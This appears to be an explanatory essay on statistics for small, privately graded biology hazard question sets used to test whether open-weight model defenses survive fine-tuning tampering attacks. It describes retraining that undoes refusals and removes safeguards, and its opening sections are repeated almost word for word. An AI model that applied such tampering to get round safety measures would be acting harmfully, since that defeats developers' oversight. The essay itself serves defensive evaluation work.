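# Statistical power of small, privately graded hazard question sets

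## What hazard question sets measure and why they are small

A hazard question set tests whether a language model has knowledge that someone could use to cause serious harm, most often in biology. Developers and researchers use these sets on open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and change. Some developers try to defend these models by changing the model or its training data so that hazardous capability should stay out of reach even after someone retrains the model. To test such a defense, a tester retrains the model and then asks it the questions. Many sets have only a few dozen or a few hundred questions. Experts write them, their owners keep them private, and a person or another model has to grade every open-ended answer. A score from so few questions is uncertain, which limits what testers can conclude about the defense.

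### Testing a defense

A developer who keeps a model's weights on its own servers can filter the model's inputs and outputs. Once the weights are public, users can switch the filters off. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) add in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the developer cannot recall copies already downloaded. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't help much either because, by their account, a few dozen steps of hostile retraining are enough to undo even the best current methods of this kind.

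Refusal rates are still a common headline figure. The abstract of Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the open-weight model Beam refuses or changes the subject on 88.9% of harmful requests. A figure like that describes the weights as released. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the released version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored 0.0 on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. Further training that rewarded compliance brought refusals on unsafe prompts close to zero, and only then could the model's answers to the same questions reveal anything about its knowledge.

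O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran nearly the full procedure in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, all with the same architecture and the same amount of text. They trained the undefended model on unfiltered text and removed documents on dual-use biology before training the defended models. They also tried a rival defense, circuit breaking, which leaves the training data unchanged and adjusts the finished model to scramble its internal processing of hazardous text.

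O'Brien and colleagues then carried out tampering attacks. A tampering attack is any modification of a model's weights meant to undo a defense. In this case, they fine-tuned (further trained) the models on 305 million tokens of biology text for up to 10,000 steps. They carried out four attack runs per model, two that updated all the weights and two that trained small add-on matrices. Each attack run has its own random seed and settings and produces one tampered model. Finally, they tested the tampered models on biology questions and compared the recovered scores. A recovered score is the share of questions a tampered model answers correctly, or the share of points it earns on a grading rubric.

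A defended model's score after an attack is hard to interpret without the undefended model's score after the same attack. Suppose the defended model recovers a score of 30%. If the undefended model reaches 60%, the defense has plausibly had some effect. If the undefended model also reaches 30%, either the defense had no effect, the attack was too weak, or the questions were too hard for any model of that size, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. Comparing the defense with other defenses then shows which one a developer should use.

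Wallace and colleagues wanted to estimate how dangerous gpt-oss could become in the hands of a capable attacker. They compared the tampered gpt-oss with OpenAI's o3 and with three rival open-weight models that they had not tampered with, and they acknowledge that this understates what the rivals could do. The closest their paper comes to testing a defense is comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, which was trained on about twice as much biology text, after both models had the same anti-refusal training. The two models presumably differ in other ways too, so the comparison is loose. Still, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release, and they say the field has no standard procedure for such tests.

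### Recognizing an answer and producing one

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to grade, and the best-known hazard set uses them. WMDP, which Li and colleagues published in 2024, contains 1,273 biology questions with four options each. A program can score them all in moments, and random guessing gets about 25% right.

A model can score well above the 25% expected from guessing without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions. They removed every question that three other language models could all answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also built a second version with 1,076 questions, which never shows the tested model the options together and bases the score on how probable the model finds each answer separately. The two versions sometimes gave different results for the defenses. Attacks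 on the model's internal activations worked surprisingly well against the filtered models on the multiple-choice version but failed on the other. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attacks made the models better at multiple-choice tests in general, which seems right to me but remains a guess.

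## What hazard question sets measure and why they are small

A hazard question set tests whether a language model has knowledge someone could use to cause serious harm, most often in biology. Developers and researchers use these sets on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. Some developers alter such a model or its training data in a way meant to prevent hazardous capability even after someone retrains the model. To check whether this defense works, a tester retrains the model and then asks it the questions. Many sets hold only a few dozen or a few hundred questions, partly because experts have to write them and a person or another model has to grade every open-ended answer. Owners often keep the sets private. A score from so few questions is uncertain, which limits what a tester can conclude about the defense.

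### Testing a defense

A developer who keeps a model's weights on its own servers can filter the model's inputs and outputs. Once the weights are public, users can switch the filters off, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) add in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the developer cannot recall copies already downloaded. Training the model itself to behave safely doesn't help much either, because by their account a few dozen steps of hostile retraining have consistently undone the best methods of this kind.

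Refusal rates are still a common headline figure. The abstract of Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the open-weight model Beam refuses or pivots on 88.9% of harmful requests. That figure describes the weights as released, and further training can change how often a model refuses. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues report that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, as released, scored 0.0 on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. The questions could measure its knowledge only after further training that rewarded compliance had brought refusals on unsafe prompts close to zero.

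In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) closely followed the full procedure. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, all with the same architecture and the same amount of text. They trained the undefended model on unfiltered data, and removed documents on dual-use biology before training the defended models. They also tested an alternative defense, circuit breaking, which leaves the training data unchanged and adjusts the finished model to scramble its internal processing of hazardous text.

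O'Brien and colleagues then ran a tampering attack, which is any modification of the weights meant to undo a defense. Their attack was fine-tuning, or further training, on 305 million tokens of biology text for up to 10,000 steps. They did four attack runs, two that updated all the weights and two that trained small add-on matrices. Each attack run had its own random seed and settings and produced one tampered model. Finally, they tested the tampered models on biology questions and compared the recovered scores. A recovered score is the share of questions a tampered model answers correctly, or the share of points it earns on a grading rubric.

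A defended model's score after an attack is hard to interpret without the undefended model's score. Suppose a defended model scores 30% after the attack (the figures here are invented). If the undefended model reaches 60% after the same attack, the defense has plausibly done something. If the undefended model also scores 30%, we can't tell from the scores alone whether the defense did nothing, the attack was weak, or the questions were too hard for any model of that size. A comparison with other defenses then shows which one a developer should use.

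Wallace and colleagues had a slightly different aim, which was to estimate how dangerous gpt-oss could become in the hands of a capable attacker. They compared the tampered gpt-oss with OpenAI's o3 and with rival open-weight models that they had not tampered with, and they acknowledge that this understates what the rivals could do. They came closest to testing a defense when they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini after giving both the same anti-refusal training. OpenAI had trained o4-mini on about twice as much biology text, but the two models presumably differ in other ways too, so the comparison is loose. Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model besides gpt-oss whose developer had reported pre-release adversarial fine-tuning tests, and they found no standard procedure for such tests.

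### Recognizing an answer and producing one

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to grade. WMDP, a widely used hazard set that Li and colleagues published in 2024, contains 1,273 biology questions with four options each. A program can check the answers against a key, and blind guessing scores about 25%.

A model can score much higher than 25% without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions. They discarded the questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also built a second version, with 1,076 questions, that never shows the tested model the options together and scores it on the probability it assigns to each answer separately. The two versions sometimes gave conflicting results about the defenses. Attacks on the model's internal activations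 worked surprisingly well against the filtered models on the multiple-choice version but failed on the other one. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that the models had learned general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. That would fit the results, but they did not test it.

An open-ended question removes most of these shortcuts. Suppose a baker follows a recipe, makes one mistake, and ends up with a flat loaf. Reading the recipe and the description of the loaf and then naming the mistake without a list is harder than picking "the yeast was too old" from four explanations, and it is the skill a person with a failed loaf needs. TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI built for its gpt-oss tests, tests this skill with laboratory protocols. For another set, described in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company rewrote 108 existing multiple-choice questions as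 short-answer ones because it considered that format harder and more realistic.

Multiple choice is still used because it is inexpensive and standardized. It also suits base models, which have had no training in conversation and may not write a gradable answer; O'Brien and colleagues kept it partly for that reason. Multi-select is a halfway form in which more than one option can be correct, so a lucky guess is rarer. Wallace and colleagues used multi-select virology questions. The set has 101 questions because gpt-oss cannot read images and the testers had to drop every question that needed one.

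### Why the sets stay small

In the gpt-oss tests, the World-class Biology, Molecular Biology Capabilities and virology questions come from work with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk. The long-form questions come from work with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific.

| Set | Items | Format | Grader | Origin and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 written, 52 scored | Short answer | Not stated | OpenAI; protocols not available online |
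| World-class Biology | 70 | Open answer | Rubric, automated | Run with SecureBio |
| Long-form biorisk questions | Not stated | Long free response | Language model with rubric; one expert checked agreement | OpenAI with Gryphon Scientific |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 | Short answer | Language model | OpenAI's rewrite of a FutureHouse multiple-choice set |
| Virology troubleshooting, text only | 101 | Multi-select | Answer key | Run with SecureBio |
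| Virology troubleshooting, with images | 350 | Multiple choice | Answer key | SecureBio; held out |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | Multi-select | Answer key | Run with SecureBio |
| WMDP, biology part (2024, for contrast) | 1,273 | Four options, one correct | Answer key | Public |

The first limit on the size of these question sets is the shortage of qualified writers. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked scientists with a PhD in a relevant field to write out protocols that they had personally used in the laboratory and that could not be found online. For each protocol, the scientist devised three errors and described the failed result. The scientists submitted more than 100 protocols, of which 52 remained after experts checked each other's work, giving 156 questions. OpenAI then recruited 12 more PhD experts to provide a human score on one question per protocol, and scored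 the models on the same 52 questions. World-class Biology has even fewer potential writers because its questions require expertise that few people have, and those people are also the obvious candidates to review the rubrics.

More recent sets look similar. A team of 14 experts wrote the 107 tasks in *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026). *BioTIER* (2026) is larger, with about 540 prompts, an estimate based on one group of 26 that makes up 4.80% of the set. However, both test whether a model refuses, so they can omit the worked-out correct answers to hazardous questions, which are probably a good part of the labor in writing sets that grade answers.

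Grading is the second cost, and unlike writing the items, it recurs, because every attack run on every model produces new answers. In a modest hypothetical case, 70 items, three models, four attack runs per model and five answers per item produce 4,200 answers. At five minutes each, an expert would need 350 hours to grade them. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of agentic biology tasks, includes high-throughput scoring among its design principles for this reason. OpenAI used a language model to grade its long-form questions and had one trusted biosecurity expert check the agreement. Actual prices are hard to find. OpenAI's two accounts of TroubleshootingBench give the number of experts and their qualifications but not their hours or fees, so anyone planning a new set has to guess at the budget or run a pilot.

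The third constraint is secrecy. Bricman (2023) pointed out in *Hashmarks* that a public hazard benchmark with its answers would amount to an FAQ on the subject its makers want to keep obscure. He proposed publishing the questions with answers scrambled by a one-way function, so that a tester can confirm a correct answer but can't recover it from the scrambled string. This doesn't work for open-ended questions, such as why an experiment failed, because changing a single character of an answer changes the whole string. Each question needs one narrow, unambiguous answer, such as the standard name of a chemical. Open-ended sets therefore tend to stay private, with both questions and reference answers withheld, and outsiders can't add to them or check them. Private sets can still share some data. *BioDisclose* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical safety, retains item identifiers and outcome labels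 so that others can redo the statistics without seeing the dangerous details.

The fine-tuning attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. A laboratory can run more attacks by renting more machines, but adding items takes more time from the same few people.

### Standard error, interval and power

In an invented example, a tampered model answers 20 of 50 questions correctly, a recovered score of 40%. With another 50 questions of the same kind, it might have got 17 or 24. The standard error measures how far a score typically falls from its long-run value because of which questions happen to be chosen. For a score of 40%, it is about 7 percentage points on 50 questions and would be about 1.4 on a set as large as WMDP's biology part.

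A 95% interval turns the standard error into a range, here roughly 26% to 54% by the simplest of several methods that the next section compares. If many testers each drew their own 50 questions and calculated a range this way, about 95% of the ranges should contain the true value. Some methods fall short of this with so few questions, so it is worth checking whether a given method does.

Power, which is calculated when planning a study, is the probability that the study will detect a difference of a stated size if that difference exists. Suppose a tampered model would score 40% in the long run with one defense and 30% with a second, better defense, and a tester asks each of the two models a different set of 50 questions. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, the tester has about an 18% chance of detecting the difference, so more than four in five such studies would report "no significant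 difference" between two defenses that do differ. Even if the gap were 20 points, from 40% down to 20%, the power would be only about 60%, short of the customary 80%. Asking both models the same questions usually increases power, by an amount calculated in the section on telling two defenses apart.

Wallace and colleagues list random noise among the limitations of their study because some of their intervals were several points wide, which made it hard to say whether two models were comparable.

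### Two things a score can estimate

The discussion above assumes that the questions are a sample from all the questions the experts might have written. That assumption is optional, since a tester may instead care only about performance on these exact items.

TroubleshootingBench illustrates the difference. Suppose a tampered model gets the same 20 of the 52 scored questions right every time it is tested. If the target is these exact questions, the model's score is 38.5%, with no uncertainty. But the same experts wrote 104 more questions about the same protocols, and the model probably wouldn't get exactly 40 of those right. The wider set of questions also includes those on the discarded protocols and those the scientists would have written in a different week. If the target is that wider set, the 52 questions are a small sample, and repeating them does not make the sample larger.

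The two targets call for different intervals, and it isn't always clear which one a published paper uses. For their hacking challenges, Wallace and colleagues kept the list of challenges fixed and resampled the model's repeated attempts at each one. This interval applies to the first target, and with enough attempts it would shrink almost to zero. For the biology sets, they give "bootstrapped" intervals, meaning they recomputed the score many times on randomly redrawn data, but they do not state whether they redrew the questions or something else.

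The first target is enough for a developer who wants to know whether an attack run changed the model's answers to a fixed checklist. A claim that a defense keeps biological knowledge out of reach has to cover more than those 52 questions, because an attacker can ask others.

The second target needs some care because "all the questions the experts might have written" is a hypothetical population, which depends on the writers, their instructions and the review that rejected about half the protocols. The questions may also not be independent draws. A model that misunderstands a protocol will probably miss all three questions about it, so 156 questions on 52 protocols provide less information than 156 questions on 156 protocols would. The items in *BioDisclose* are variants of a smaller number of scenarios, so its intervals treat each scenario as a cluster.

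An interval also does not account for the gap between the questions experts write and what an attacker would need. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, includes sample wording that describes a virology troubleshooting test as still informative to its makers, even though it does not specifically cover pathogens with a history of use as weapons. Whether such a test is informative is a judgment about relevance, and adding more questions of the same kind would not settle it. The intervals, sample sizes and budgets in the following sections all refer to the second target and are subject to this limit.

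## How to put an interval around one score

In an invented example, a tampered model answers 15 of 50 questions correctly, a recovered score of 30%. The tester wants a 95% interval for the score this model would get on all the questions the experts might have written. The methods in this section account only for chance in which questions ended up in the set. Grading mistakes and variation between attack runs add further uncertainty.

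### The textbook interval

The usual formula is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the share of correct answers and $n$ is the number of questions. The square root is the standard error, and 95% of a normal (bell-shaped) distribution lies within 1.96 standard errors of its middle. For 15 of 50 the standard error is 6.5 percentage points, so the interval runs from 17.3% to 42.7%. Statisticians call this the Wald interval. It relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results is approximately normal even if the individual results are only ever right or wrong.

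Fifty questions aren't always enough for the formula, though. It also estimates the standard error from the observed score, which works badly when that score is near 0% or 100%. If a model gets 0 of 50 right, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though fifty wrong answers don't prove that the model could never give a right one. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports zero-width intervals when the formula is applied to real models' results on 20 tool-use questions and on 15 competition math problems.

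The interval can also include impossible scores. For 2 correct out of 50, it runs from −1.4% to 9.4%. With 50 questions, this happens whenever a model gets one, two or three right, or one, two or three wrong. A tester can cut off the negative part, but the upper end is still too low, since better methods put it at about 13.5%. The upper end matters most in a test of a defense, because it puts a limit on how much knowledge the attack might have recovered. The formula is also least reliable for the defenses a developer would most like to report, because a defense that works well produces low scores.

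### Three better intervals

The Wilson interval uses the same normal approximation but does not estimate the standard error from the observed score. It goes through every candidate for the true score, works out the standard error that candidate would imply, and keeps the candidate if the observed score lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. A true score of 5%, for example, implies a standard error of 3.1 points on 50 questions, so an observed score of 0% is quite compatible with it. Solving for the smallest and largest candidates that survive gives

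$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}, \qquad z=1.96.$$

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, explains the middle of the Wilson interval as a weighted average of the observed score and one half, as if the tester had added about four questions and the model had got two of them right. The pull toward one half is noticeable with 30 questions and negligible with several hundred. The Agresti-Coull interval uses the same idea as a shortcut, adding two right and two wrong answers and then applying the textbook formula. For 15 of 50, that means 17 of 54, which gives 19.1% to 43.9%, almost the same as the Wilson interval.

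The Clopper-Pearson interval avoids the normal approximation and uses exact binomial probabilities. For $k$ correct answers, its lower end $\theta_L$ is the true score at which a model would have only a 2.5% chance of getting $k$ or more right. Its upper end $\theta_U$ is the true score at which the model would have only a 2.5% chance of getting $k$ or fewer right:

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\theta_L^{\,i}(1-\theta_L)^{n-i}=0.025, \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\theta_U^{\,i}(1-\theta_U)^{n-i}=0.025.$$

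The lower end is 0 if no answer is correct, and the upper end is 1 if all are correct. The interval's coverage is at least 95% whatever the true score is. This guarantee makes the interval wider, and the coverage is usually higher than the 95% the tester asked for.

The Beta-posterior interval is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, which is a distribution of how plausible each true score seemed before the test, and updates it with the results. If every score from 0 to 1 was equally plausible beforehand, then after $k$ correct answers out of $n$ the distribution is

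$$\text{Beta}(1+k,\; 1+n-k),$$

and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. Strictly, this is a claim about probability given the prior, and not about how often the method succeeds in repeated studies. In practice the two readings lead to very similar numbers here.

All four methods applied to a set of 50 questions give these 95% intervals, in percent:

| Correct answers | Textbook | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Beta posterior |
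|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 7.1 | 0 to 7.1 | 0.0 to 7.0 |
| 2 of 50 | −1.4 to 9.4 | 1.1 to 13.5 | 0.5 to 13.7 | 1.2 to 13.5 |
| 15 of 50 | 17.3 to 42.7 | 19.1 to 43.8 | 17.9 to 44.6 | 19.1 to 43.8 |

For a score of 30%, the choice of method moves each end of the interval by only a point or two, and the size of the set matters far more. The Wilson interval is about 19% to 44% with 50 questions, 21% to 42% with 70, and 24% to 37% with 200. Going from 50 questions to 70 might take weeks of extra expert work, but it narrows the interval of about 25 points by less than four. Halving the width takes roughly four times as many questions.

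### When the model gets nothing right

Suppose that a tampered model gets 0 of 50 right. The tester now only wants to know how high the true score could be, so a one-sided bound makes sense, provided that the tester chose it before seeing the result. If the true score is $\theta$, the chance of getting all 50 wrong is $(1-\theta)^{50}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $\theta$ at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

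$$1-0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058.$$

The result is therefore compatible with a true score of up to about 6%. Dividing 3 by the number of questions gives a quick estimate of this upper limit. The two-sided intervals in the table reach 7% because they allow only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end.

A test can show that an attack probably recovered less than some stated amount, but it can never show that the attack recovered nothing, because no finite question set brings this bound to zero. If all the answers are incorrect, that amount is 4.2% with 70 questions and 1.5% with 200. To get the bound below 1%, a tester would need 299 questions, all answered incorrectly, and most of the sets in the previous section have fewer.

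Whether 6% is reassuring depends on what the questions ask. If any single correct answer would remove a serious obstacle for an attacker, a model that scores below 6% could still be dangerous. The bound also describes only how often the model answers correctly, not why. For example, a bound on the released gpt-oss model's score of 0.0 would have reflected its refusals rather than its knowledge.

### How often each interval is right

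An interval method is easy to check by simulation, because whoever runs the simulation chooses the true score. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true scores at random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. For each score, they simulated 200 question sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 sets. They computed the intervals for every set and counted how many contained the true score.

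In an experiment by Bowyer and colleagues, the textbook 95% interval contained the true score 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. It did so less often on smaller sets, where the Wilson and Beta-posterior intervals stayed close to 95%. The researchers repeated the experiment with five random seeds and estimated the standard error of their coverage figures at about 0.1 percentage points, so chance doesn't explain the shortfall from 95%.

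A shortfall of 2.5 points may not sound like much. However, it is an average over all true scores, and the textbook interval does much better in the middle of the range than at the ends. Take a model with a true score of 2%. It will get all 50 questions wrong in 36% of studies (0.98 to the power of 50), and every one of those studies will report an interval of 0% to 0%, which misses. Adding up the binomial probabilities in this way for a set of 50 questions gives the exact coverage of each nominal 95% interval:

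| True score | Textbook | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Beta posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 64% | 92% | 98% | 92% |
| 10% | 88% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 30% | 93% | 96% | 97% | 96% |

The Wilson interval isn't perfect either, since its coverage is 92% when the true score is 2%. A tester who needs guaranteed coverage at very low scores can use the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is wider.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports similar results from a larger set of simulations, which tested methods for evalstats, a software package that picks a statistical method to suit the data. For yes/no scores, Arawjo used twelve true scores from 2% to 98% and simulated 2,000 question sets for each combination of true score and set size. The textbook interval's average coverage was 69.1% with 15 questions, 87.5% with 50 and 91.3% with 100. The Wilson interval's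 average coverage stayed between 94.6% and 96.0% across set sizes, and its lowest coverage for any single combination was 90.8%. When he drew small samples from real benchmark results, the textbook interval covered the full benchmark's score 90.6% of the time and the Wilson interval 95.8%.

Arawjo's figures for the textbook interval are lower than those of Bowyer and colleagues, apparently mainly because seven of his twelve true scores lie within 10 points of 0% or 100%. His mix of true scores is probably more relevant to a defense that might hold recovered scores to a few percent. He found that the Jeffreys interval, a Beta posterior with a slightly different prior, performed about as well as Wilson, and he recommended Wilson only because he wanted to use non-Bayesian methods throughout.

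Both sets of simulations also give evidence against bootstrap intervals, which are common in published evaluations. For a set of 50, the basic version repeatedly draws 50 results from the observed ones, allowing repeats, and reports the middle 95% of the recomputed scores. If all 50 answers were wrong, every redrawn set will also be all wrong, and the interval again has zero width. Arawjo measured 87.8% coverage for the basic bootstrap with 50 questions, about the same as for the textbook interval, and he strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for sets of fewer than 100. If OpenAI's researchers redrew the questions to compute their bootstrapped gpt-oss intervals, the intervals around scores near 0% or 100% on the smaller biology sets are probably too narrow.

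Anglin ran separate simulations with 10 to 250 items and true values from 50% to 95%. The textbook interval and the basic bootstrap were the least accurate methods tested. This should also hold for low scores, because both methods treat right and wrong answers symmetrically. For analysts who want to keep the bootstrap, she suggests adding one or two imaginary right answers and the same number of wrong ones before resampling.

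An interval with good coverage can still be too wide to be informative when the question set is small. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), on testing AI agents that operate computers, adopts the Wilson interval because the textbook interval shrinks to zero width at 0% and 100%, and describes it as reliable with as few as three attempts. After three failures in three attempts, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 56%. That may well be reliable, but it rules out only success rates above 56%.

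### The case for the textbook interval

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends computing the standard error from the central limit theorem and using the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors as the interval. This approach extends to groups of related questions, partial credit and differences between two models, with a short formula for each, whereas the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson methods handle a single yes/no score and don't extend as easily. Miller also regards bootstrapping as unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated.

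He says the number of questions must be large. Bowyer and colleagues don't dispute the method when it is, but they reply that nobody can tell in advance whether a given number is large enough, because that depends on the true score, which the test is meant to measure. The alternatives are about as easy to compute and no worse for large sets, so they see little reason to take the risk.

For a single yes/no score, Bowyer and colleagues have the better argument. Switching to the Wilson interval takes one line of code, and a tester with a large set and a middling score loses nothing by doing so. With 200 questions and a score of 30%, for example, the textbook interval is 23.6% to 36.4% and Wilson's is 24.1% to 36.7%. Miller's formulas are still useful for planning a study and for the cases below where no simple alternative exists.

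The objection to the Bayesian interval is that it depends on the prior. Bowyer and colleagues tested this by drawing true scores from distributions that didn't match their uniform prior, including one representing a weak model, with scores clustered around 17%. The mismatch made the Beta-posterior intervals too wide on small sets, but this problem faded fairly quickly as the number of questions grew. In this setting, an interval that is too wide is a safer mistake than one that is too narrow. A uniform prior also avoids arguments over whether the developer's expectations influenced the interval. A developer who expects a defense to work could instead choose a prior concentrated near zero and get a narrower interval, but part of the apparent precision would then come from the developer's confidence in the defense.

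### Related questions

All the intervals so far assume that the questions are independent, which is doubtful for a set such as TroubleshootingBench, with its three questions on each of 52 protocols.

Statisticians describe such groups as clusters. Miller gives a standard error that allows for them:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\sqrt{\text{SE}^2+\frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{\text{pairs}} d_i\,d_j}, \qquad d_i=s_i-\bar{s}$$

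Here $s_i$ is the score on question $i$, $\bar{s}$ is the average score, and $d_i$ is the difference between them. The sum multiplies the differences for each pair of questions in the same cluster, counting each pair once. If the model tends to get both questions right or both wrong, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows. If the answers within a cluster are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the ordinary standard error remains.

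When every cluster has the same number of questions $m$, and any two scores in a cluster have the correlation $r$, the formula becomes much simpler. Each of the $n$ questions then has $m-1$ partners, and each pairing adds $r$ times the variance of a single score. The variance of the average is therefore larger than it would be for independent questions by the factor

$$1+(m-1)r,$$

which is the design effect. Dividing the number of questions by it gives the effective number of questions.

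With three questions per protocol and an assumed correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, so the 156 questions carry as much information as 78 independent ones. For a score of 30%, the Wilson interval widens from 23–38% to 21–41%. On this assumption, scoring all 156 questions instead of the 52 that OpenAI used would have tripled the grading work and increased the information by half.

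The 156 questions would be equivalent to 130 independent ones if the correlation were 0.1, but to only 52 if it were 1. Apparently no one has published the correlation for a hazard set, but Miller's measurements on other benchmarks, made with Anthropic's models, suggest a plausible range. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one 0.44, so the correct interval was about three times as wide, and the questions carried only as much information as about 1,030 independent ones. The ratio of the two standard errors was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 math problems in ten languages each, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Ignoring differences in cluster size, the design effect formula gives correlations of roughly 0.5 for DROP, 0.3 for MGSM and 0.1 for RACE-H. The correlation among three questions about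 deliberate errors in the same protocol could fall anywhere in that range, so 0.5 is a cautious assumption, though not an extreme one.

The clustered standard error has the same weakness as the textbook formula on small sets. If every answer is wrong, every score equals the average, so the standard error is zero. Bowyer and colleagues simulated sets in which each cluster had its own difficulty, and both the ordinary and clustered intervals fell short of their nominal coverage when there were few questions. Only a Bayesian method with a separate success rate for each cluster reached nominal coverage at every set size. They provide the code for it, which is about a dozen lines long.

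A simpler option is to put the effective number of questions into the Wilson formula. Anglin found that analytic intervals for clustered data need this adjustment and also the right degrees of freedom, which in practice means a multiplier somewhat larger than 1.96. The multiplier is larger because a few clusters give only a rough estimate of how much clusters differ. It would be about 2.01 with 52 protocols, which makes little difference, but 2.26 with 10.

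Clustering also raises the upper bound on the accuracy of a model that gets nothing right. For a score of 0 out of 156, the bound is 1.9% if the questions are independent and 3.8% if they carry only as much information as 78 independent ones. The tester can't estimate the correlation between questions when every score is the same, so it has to come from another model's results on the same questions, or the tester has to assume a value and report it.

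### Partial credit

Some sets use a rubric, so an answer can earn 0.4 or 0.75 of a point. Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and the simple Beta posterior all start from a count of right and wrong answers, and with partial credit there is no such count. The standard error now has to come from how much the item scores actually vary:

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i}(s_i-\bar{s})^2}$$

Putting the average rubric score into the yes/no formula, $p(1-p)/n$, is a mistake. It makes the interval too wide, because scores with a given average vary most when every score is either 0 or 1. Miller points out that the technical report for Meta's Llama 3 models made this mistake. Suppose 50 answers average 30% with a standard deviation of 25 points. The correct standard error is 3.5 points, which gives an interval of about 23% to 37%, while the yes/no formula would give 17% to 43%. Partial credit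 can make the score from a small set noticeably more precise, as long as the graders award partial points consistently.

The plus-or-minus interval still misses the true average too often when most scores are zero, which is likely after a successful defense. Arawjo simulated scores on a continuous scale from 0 to 1, including cases in which 70% of the answers scored zero. With the slightly larger multiplier for small samples, the interval covered the true average 87.9% of the time with 15 items and 92.7% with 50. He recommends the logit-t interval, which covered it 95.4% and 95.1% of the time at the same sample sizes. This method converts the average score into log-odds, builds the interval on that scale and converts the two ends back, so they can't fall outside 0 to 1. In the invented example it gives about 23% to 38%. When all the scores are identical and the interval would have zero width,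 evalstats uses the Clopper-Pearson interval instead.

A tester could also set a pass mark, count each answer as a pass or a fail, and use the Wilson interval. The result is easy to explain, but it loses the extra precision and depends on the pass mark, so the tester should fix the mark before seeing any scores.

In every version, the sample size is the number of questions. A set of 70 questions, each with a ten-point rubric, still has 70 observations. The ten points for one answer depend on the same piece of understanding, so counting all 700 points as separate results would make the interval far too narrow. Repeated answers to the same question are not separate observations either.

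## How many questions it takes to tell two defenses apart

A developer choosing between two defenses needs to know whether their scores differ by more than chance would explain. Finding out usually takes more questions than a hazard set contains. An interval around one score is not enough, because it describes only one tampered model.

This and later sections use an invented example in which a tester carries out the same attack on two defended models. If the tester could ask every question the experts might have written, the model with defense A would answer 25% correctly and the model with defense B 40%. Defense A is better by 15 percentage points, but the tester has to find this out from a limited set of questions. For now, each defense has one tampered model, which answers each question once. The next section covers repeated answers, several attack runs and the choice of the strongest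 attack.

### Separate question sets

If two laboratories each test one defense on their own private set, or use the same set but publish only total scores, outsiders cannot match the answers item by item. As Bowyer and colleagues point out, the comparison then has to treat the two scores as independent.

Suppose each set has $n$ items. The observed difference between the scores will vary around the true difference $\delta$, here 0.15, depending on which items each set contains. Its standard error is

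$$\text{SE}_1=\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)}{n}}.$$

A significance test asks how large a difference chance would produce if the defenses were equally good. Both models would then have the same true score $\bar p$, which the tester estimates by averaging the two scores (32.5% in the example), and the standard error would be

$$\text{SE}_0=\sqrt{\frac{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}{n}}.$$

At the 5% level, the tester calls a difference significant if it is larger than $1.96\,\text{SE}_0$. In 80% of studies, the observed difference will be larger than $\delta-0.84\,\text{SE}_1$, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its middle. The study therefore has 80% power when these two thresholds coincide. Setting them equal and solving for $n$ gives

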